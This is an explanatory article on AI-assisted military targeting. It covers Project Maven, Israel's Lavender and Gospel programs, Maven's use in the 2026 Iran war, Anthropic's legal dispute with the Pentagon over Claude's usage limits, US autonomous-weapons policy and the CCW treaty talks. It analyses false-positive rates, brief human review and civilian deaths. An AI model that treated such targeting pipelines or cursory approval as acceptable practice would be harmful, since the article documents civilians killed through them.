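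Maven Smart System first puts data from different sources on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The sources can include drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition programs look for objects like those in their training pictures and draw a yellow box around each candidate.

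Programs of this type usually give each candidate a score for how closely it resembles, say, a military truck, and someone has to set the minimum score. A low minimum catches more of the real trucks but also more delivery vans. When targets are rare, even a good program produces many false candidates. Suppose a district contains 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military, and the program recognises 90 per cent of the military vehicles and mislabels 1 per cent of the others:

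correct candidates = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false candidates = 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

The program has labelled about 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly, yet more than half of its yellow boxes are wrong.

Human review is supposed to remove those errors. An analyst accepts or rejects each label, and others decide whether the object is a lawful target and how urgent it is. The score doesn't help them decide whether a target is lawful, because an army truck full of wounded men looks like any other army truck. For each approved target, Maven ranks the available aircraft and launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike. A user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

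### Project Maven

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017 with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had filmed far more footage than analysts could watch. The problem was larger for commercial satellite images. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

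According to the Department of Defense, Colonel Drew Cukor, the marine who ran the project, wanted software that could recognise 38 classes of object, chiefly for the war against the Islamic State. He later said that analysts had been spending 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Google supplied some of the early image recognition. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war". Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review. That was accurate, but the employees were worried about what people would do with the flagged images. Google let the contract lapse, and Palantir took over.

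In October 2019 American special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson to describe a strike nearby. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. People judged it hostile, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Barakat, the only survivor, the vehicle was carrying him and two friends, all farm workers, home from an olive press. He lost an arm, and his friends died. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

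In an exercise in North Carolina the following summer, a program scanned satellite images and proposed an old tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

Most of the published figures on Maven concern speed and staffing. Some come from Manson's book by way of Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site.

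| Measure | Before Maven | With Maven | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in a targeting cell of similar performance | Over 2,000 (Iraq war) | About 20 (exercises) | Probasco |
| Separate systems between detection and strike | Eight or nine | One | CSIS |
| Time from detection to strike | Hours | Minutes | Hvylya |
| Targets a day | 100 | 5,000 | Hvylya |

The last row probably describes the system's capacity rather than any army's actual use of it. An anonymous official told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had then multiplied that speed by five, which together would turn 100 targets into 5,000.

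Army leaders also hoped that firing units would make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to fire. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

Fewer figures are available on accuracy, and they are less favourable. In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. It had been trained mostly on pictures of deserts and did worse elsewhere. The software has probably improved since, but the Pentagon has not published figures showing by how much.

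### Gospel and Lavender

Israel began bombing Gaza after Hamas-led attackers killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Reporters at the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, later described three programs that the military was using, and The Conversation summarises their reporting. Habsora, or the Gospel, picks out buildings that militants may be using and generates targets "almost automatically". Lavender marks people, and Where's Daddy? alerts the military when a marked person goes home, often to a family.

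Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. By their account, the Lavender program compared data on most of Gaza's population with the habits of known militants and gave each person a score from 1 to 100. Officers set the minimum score for the list of proposed targets, so they could lengthen the list by lowering the minimum. At its longest, the list held 37,000 people.

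| | What the officers told +972 | What the Israeli military answered |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | In the first weeks, the army relied on it almost completely | It does not use AI to identify terrorists; the system is a database that helps analysts |
| Wrong names | About 10 per cent | Gave no figure |
| Human review | Often about 20 seconds, to check that the target was male | Analysts examine each target before a strike |
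| Civilian deaths allowed | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and over 100 for some senior commanders | Denied causing excessive casualties |

One officer called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp", in a passage that Longreads (2024) reprints. The Israeli military insisted that the data were only advisory and that people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny in its statement that Lavender existed.

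The two accounts conflict mainly over how carefully people checked the names. Their other claims can be reconciled, because a database can also produce scores, and an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name has formally made the decision. Six insiders broadly agree, which is serious evidence, but they are anonymous, they were mostly describing the first weeks of the war, and nobody outside the military has seen the records that would settle the question.

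The 10 per cent figure is also less reliable than it looks. It came from a manual check of several hundred names early in the war, and its accuracy depends more on what the checkers counted as correct than on the size of the sample. One officer complained that the people who trained Lavender had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the term just as loosely, the true share of wrong names was higher.

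### Twenty seconds a name

Suppose a program of this kind proposes 1,000 names with a 10 per cent error rate, and one officer spends 20 seconds on each:

wrong names = 1,000 × 0.10 = 100

review time = 1,000 × 20 seconds = 20,000 seconds ≈ 5 hours 33 minutes

One officer could approve the whole list in less than a working day. If the officer checks only whether each target is a man, he or she will catch just the women. Suppose ten of the 100 wrong names belong to women. Removing them leaves 90 wrong names out of 990, which lowers the error rate from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent.

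Most of the errors the officers described to Abraham were of a different kind. They involved men with the same name as a militant, militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. To catch the last of these, a reviewer has to find out who is carrying the phone now, which requires evidence beyond what produced the score. A reviewer who sees only the score and a summary has little to check the score against, and automation bias makes it easier to agree.

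If a proper check took half an hour, the list would need 500 hours of work. Twenty people could finish it in just over three eight-hour shifts. That is a delay, but a large intelligence service can spare 20 people, so a 20-second review is a policy choice rather than a requirement of the software.

Commanders also decide how many bystanders a strike may kill. With a limit of 15 for each junior militant, 1,000 strikes could kill up to 15,000 bystanders without breaking the rule. That maximum is not a forecast, but it is far larger than the 100 wrong names, and a perfectly accurate list would not have lowered it.

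### The war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports for Newsweek that American officers used Maven from the first day, when the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 9 March the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a permanent budget programme.

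Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using advanced AI tools. According to CSET, Georgetown's technology policy centre, he said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. The Americans had struck 5,500 targets by then and 13,000 by late March. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical essay, puts the total at 13,500 and claims that Maven supported almost all of the strikes. It cites a Reuters report of 20 March, which appeared about a week before the count reached 13,000, so the claim needs a better source.

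These totals average roughly 450 targets a day, less than a tenth of the 5,000 that Maven could supposedly handle. In July Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, though Iran was still fighting in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. The figures support his view, since finding targets faster does not help much once an air force has run out of targets worth hitting.

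One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. American officials have told reporters that the United States was involved. Press accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The public knows that Maven supported the day's bombing, but still does not know whether its software proposed the school, what score or label the school had, or how long anyone looked at it.

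Outdated intelligence can cause such a mistake without any AI. In 1999 American planners using old maps targeted the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the bombing killed three people. But a system that generates targets faster also produces mistaken targets from outdated records faster. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated record will find that the two agree. Only new information, such as a recent picture of children in a playground, would reveal the error.

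### Is approval a formality?

Judging how carefully people review proposed targets requires knowing what share of the wrong ones they reject. The number they approve doesn't show this, because if a list is 90 per cent correct, a careful reviewer and a careless one will both approve most of it. Airports measure something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. An army could plant false names or harmless buildings in its target lists and count how many its officers caught. Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli military has published such a test.

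CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". There are decent reasons to expect a gain. A program that recognises 60 per cent of objects is worse than an analyst, but much of the drone footage would otherwise have gone unwatched. A shared map could also have prevented some of the confusion before the Uruzgan strike of 2010. But CSIS presents evidence only about time and labour, and does not compare civilian deaths or mistaken strikes with and without Maven.

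Shabibi looked for evidence that Maven's software had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017, but found none, and found that the harm had risen. This weakens the claim that the software makes strikes safer for civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the deaths. President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year, and the military keeps secret which strikes used the software.

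Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions nobody had challenged, and that AI that copies existing practice can speed up such errors. He was more worried about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a person or a machine decides. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they don't get them.

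If the six officers told the truth, approval was close to a formality in the first weeks in Gaza. Nobody has shown this for the American system, though the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests it. The claim of better accuracy is unproven for both systems.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Maven's language functions have run on Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Analysts can ask it questions in plain English, and language models can search thousands of detections for patterns. Anthropic permitted this kind of work, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". On 27 February 2026, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not drop those limits. The Pentagon got six months to phase them out and was still using them when the war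 began.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this happened. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company three days to agree, or he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without limits.

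Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. One possible reason the clause still mattered is that American law does not require a human in the loop, so "all lawful uses" could include an autonomous weapon if a later secretary wanted one. Anthropic wanted a contractual commitment, whereas Parnell was describing a policy that the Pentagon can change by itself.

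The complaint about a veto had some basis too. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. A commander could hardly do that in a battle. But the limits were only written terms. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and could not change the model or switch it off once it was installed.

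Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government could choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second law. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

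Gregory Katsas, one of the judges in that majority, had worried at the May hearing that "the model is still unpredictable", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The worry applies to other companies' models too. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and it has since arranged for SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to supply models for its classified networks. Google's staff had forced it out of Maven eight years earlier.

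As of September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

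## National policy and international talks, 2012–2026

Apart from the laws of war, the main American limit on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which a defense secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. According to Work, the Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012 because weapon designers had asked how much autonomy it would allow.

### What the directive requires

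The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed level, and American diplomats have said the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A person can exercise this judgment when switching the weapon on. An officer who sends a weapon like the Harpy over empty desert for two hours, knowing which types of radar it attacks, could satisfy the rule without learning which radar it hit. The directive therefore does not require a person in or on the loop, as Work confirms.

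A weapon must also stop or get instructions from a person if it cannot finish its attack within the time its commander intended. The same concern had already helped to end LOCAAS, the small American weapon that searched for vehicles by itself. Work says Pentagon leaders thought the risk of an unintended engagement was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or flew longer. A data link would have let LOCAAS get instructions from a person, but it would have raised the price, and an enemy could have attacked the link.

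Under the 2023 revision, three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The officials are the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary in charge of research (for the first approval) or acquisition (for the second). The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The table shows how the 2023 rules apply to some typical weapons.

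| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself to a tank its pilot has marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles flying at a crewed ship | No | It defends people against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle by hand |
| Supervised gun that does the same for an uncrewed ship | No | The 2023 revision added this exemption |
| Jammer that picks which radars to jam | No | It is non-lethal and acts only on equipment |
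| Supervised gun that picks out people approaching a base | Yes | The exemptions for defence cover only equipment as a target |
| Loitering munition that searches for tanks | Yes | It selects its own targets and is not a local defence |

The distinction between people and equipment is sensible, but the exemptions rest on the assumption that supervised defences are safe. A new Patriot would be exempt, although a Patriot battery in automatic mode killed an American pilot in 2003.

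### From caution to mass purchase

In August 2023, seven months after the revision, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months. China had more ships, missiles and troops near its own coast, and Hicks wanted to offset them with machines the United States could accept losing. One of the first purchases was the Switchblade 600, a larger version of the backpack loitering munition. An operator picks its target, so buying it in bulk raised no question under the directive. According to press reports, Replicator had delivered hundreds of machines rather than thousands by the August 2025 deadline.

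Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, went further on 30 September 2026 and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it will have "service-like authorities", so it could buy equipment and develop its own specialists somewhat as the Army or Navy does. A four-star officer will lead it. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the new command. The team's leaders are Owen West, who had been running the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.

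Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, in which English archers beat a larger French army. The comparison is a little odd because longbowmen trained for years, while part of the appeal of autonomous drones is that they need fewer trained people.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a memo of 30 November the Pentagon means to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working, at least in a basic form, by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress does not pass any, according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which roughly means destroying things that cost more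 than the drones do. The mission does not specify how many of those drones will choose their own targets.

### Twelve years of talks

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework, and states add a separate protocol to it for each kind of weapon, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The early meetings were informal. In 2016, the convention's Fifth Review Conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to the *Final report* (2025) of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

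In 2019 the member states endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to these weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should check whether a new weapon is lawful before adopting it. The technology should also not be described as if it were human. The principles are not legally binding, and they were general enough for countries that disagreed on most other issues to accept.

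By the early 2020s many delegations favoured banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but they disagreed about which to ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to ban those that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. France and Germany proposed banning only those that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. An army that sent an autonomous drone into a town to hunt for soldiers would break the Red Cross's rule but could argue that it had complied with the French and German one, since an officer had ordered the mission.

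China's position was narrower still. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It later described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can switch off and that can expand their own abilities by learning. Few armies would want such weapons, so China could support the ban without giving up much.

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. That December the General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and in 2024 it passed another by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for both but voted against in 2025. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".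 The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), and China abstained.

The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. Reuters counted about 100 countries backing binding rules at the Geneva conference (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots counts 130 in favour and about a dozen against (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026).

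### A definition at last

In 2023 the CCW's members gave the expert group the modest task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes the task in full. The Dutch chair kept revising a draft, and in September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that it was good enough to start negotiating from. The members' annual meeting that November did not act on this. It skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. A year after Brazil's statement, more than 70 countries agreed that the draft was ready for negotiations.

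On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its elements, including a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which it had been discussing for a decade. By this description, such a system consists of at least one weapon and other technology "operating together", and it can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The description excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and timing.

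The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the wording leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts covered only parts that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A launcher would count, but a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery would not, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said that "operating together" means the same. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third machine attack it, and the three may change from hour to hour. The word "capable" widens the description further. A radar or a data-analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply one with data, and its owner might then have to review whether it is lawful.

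A system like Maven falls outside the description as long as a person chooses each target. If an army connected the same software to drones that attack whatever it labels, the combined system would probably fall inside the description, even though neither the software nor the drones had changed. The description therefore treats autonomy as a property of how people and machines are arranged rather than of a machine itself, which is accurate but will be hard to apply.

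日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese report based on the conference documents, also summarises what the elements say states should do to obey the laws of war. States should keep such weapons under responsible human command and control, limit the kinds of target and the scale, duration and area of the operation, and ensure the weapon can be switched off where feasible. They should guard against biased data and automation bias, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The one-hour rule for drifting mines in 1907 also limited how long a weapon stays dangerous, but the elements set no numerical limit.

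They contain no specific bans either. The Red Cross complained that the experts had only restated general principles. It said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text.

### Geneva, November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference, which met from 16 to 20 November, had to decide what to do with the elements. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the subject, suggested two years. In a paper dated 4 November, the United States asked for a voluntary text and five years.

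| | What states would write | When | Meeting days in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 30 |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 50 |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 20 |

The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU* (Løvold, 2026), it had been expected to object to the practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and delegates did much of their bargaining in private.

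*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relied partly on what delegates told him in the corridors. By Thursday evening every operative part of Schialer's text was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed sure what that was. This became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and finally just an instrument. At about two on Saturday morning the screen showed a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. The delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

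In his headline, Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally. In his account, both countries weakened the text during the week, but only Russia made the final refusals. The United States got close to the outcome it wanted without having to block anything at the end. Most European countries were on the other side. Austria, Belgium and Ireland had sponsored the one-year plan, and Norway had asked for a strong mandate with prohibitions.

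Under the decision, the expert group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. It is to write, by consensus, a text setting out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how to put those laws into practice. It is also to consider whether the law needs developing. The group is due to report to the members' annual meeting in 2028 and recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. No state has promised to accept that recommendation, and none has to change what it builds or uses in the meantime.

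Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, called the result a significant achievement. He told AFP that the next two years should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states may regulate instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Campaigners called the result a failure. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, explained it by saying that "diplomats are very slow," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

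After three years of collecting elements of an instrument, the group now has to write the instrument itself. The removal of "negotiate" from the mandate probably matters less than campaigners said, because Russia could also have vetoed the treaty in 2028 under a mandate to negotiate by consensus. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" is worse, because those words would have required the text to forbid something.

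### Is a treaty worth having?

The United States argued in its November paper that states can revise a voluntary text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use it properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

Governments can adopt a voluntary text faster than a binding one, but they can also drop it quickly. Binding texts can change too, as when the CCW's members revised their protocol on land mines in 1996, though only after mines had killed many more people.

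A more serious argument against a ban is that it might lead to more civilian deaths if software can recognise targets better than people can. Work cites an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people had made most of those mistakes. But the Red Cross and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, have proposed banning only autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can adequately predict. Their bans would still allow software that helps a person recognise targets, as well as missile defences, homing weapons and most of the drones in Ukraine. To answer these proposals, the United States would have to show that a machine picking out people by itself does better than a person using the same software, which nobody has done so far.

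Supporters also want to act before armies come to depend on the weapons. Drones that pick their own targets are still mostly in testing, so some time remains, though probably not many years.

Verification is the hardest practical problem. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with nuclear weapons. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons that came through the casing. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no comparable physical measurement that both sides' experts would accept. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network works, but not well enough to settle a dispute between hostile governments.

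They are right about inspecting weapons before a war. However, many of the laws of war concern use and, like the blinding laser protocol, have no inspectors. Investigators look afterwards at what happened, as Ukrainian officials did with the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could make that easier by requiring armies to record what each weapon detected and why it attacked. A state that cheats would not hand over the record, but armies that meant to comply could at least use theirs to find their own mistakes.

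The remaining objection to a treaty is that the countries that matter most would stay out. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, and 111 of the 128 members have joined the one on blinding lasers. 日本時事新聞 argues that if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States refuse a treaty, Japan would be restricting itself while its neighbours' weapons went unregulated. Japan's government has preferred effective rules to binding ones.

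Some observers and former military officials now think states should be ready to negotiate outside the CCW, so that no country would have a veto. This approach worked for anti-personnel mines. After the CCW failed to ban them, a group of governments wrote their own treaty in 1997. Most countries joined, and although the United States, Russia and China did not, production and trade still fell sharply. But Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine.
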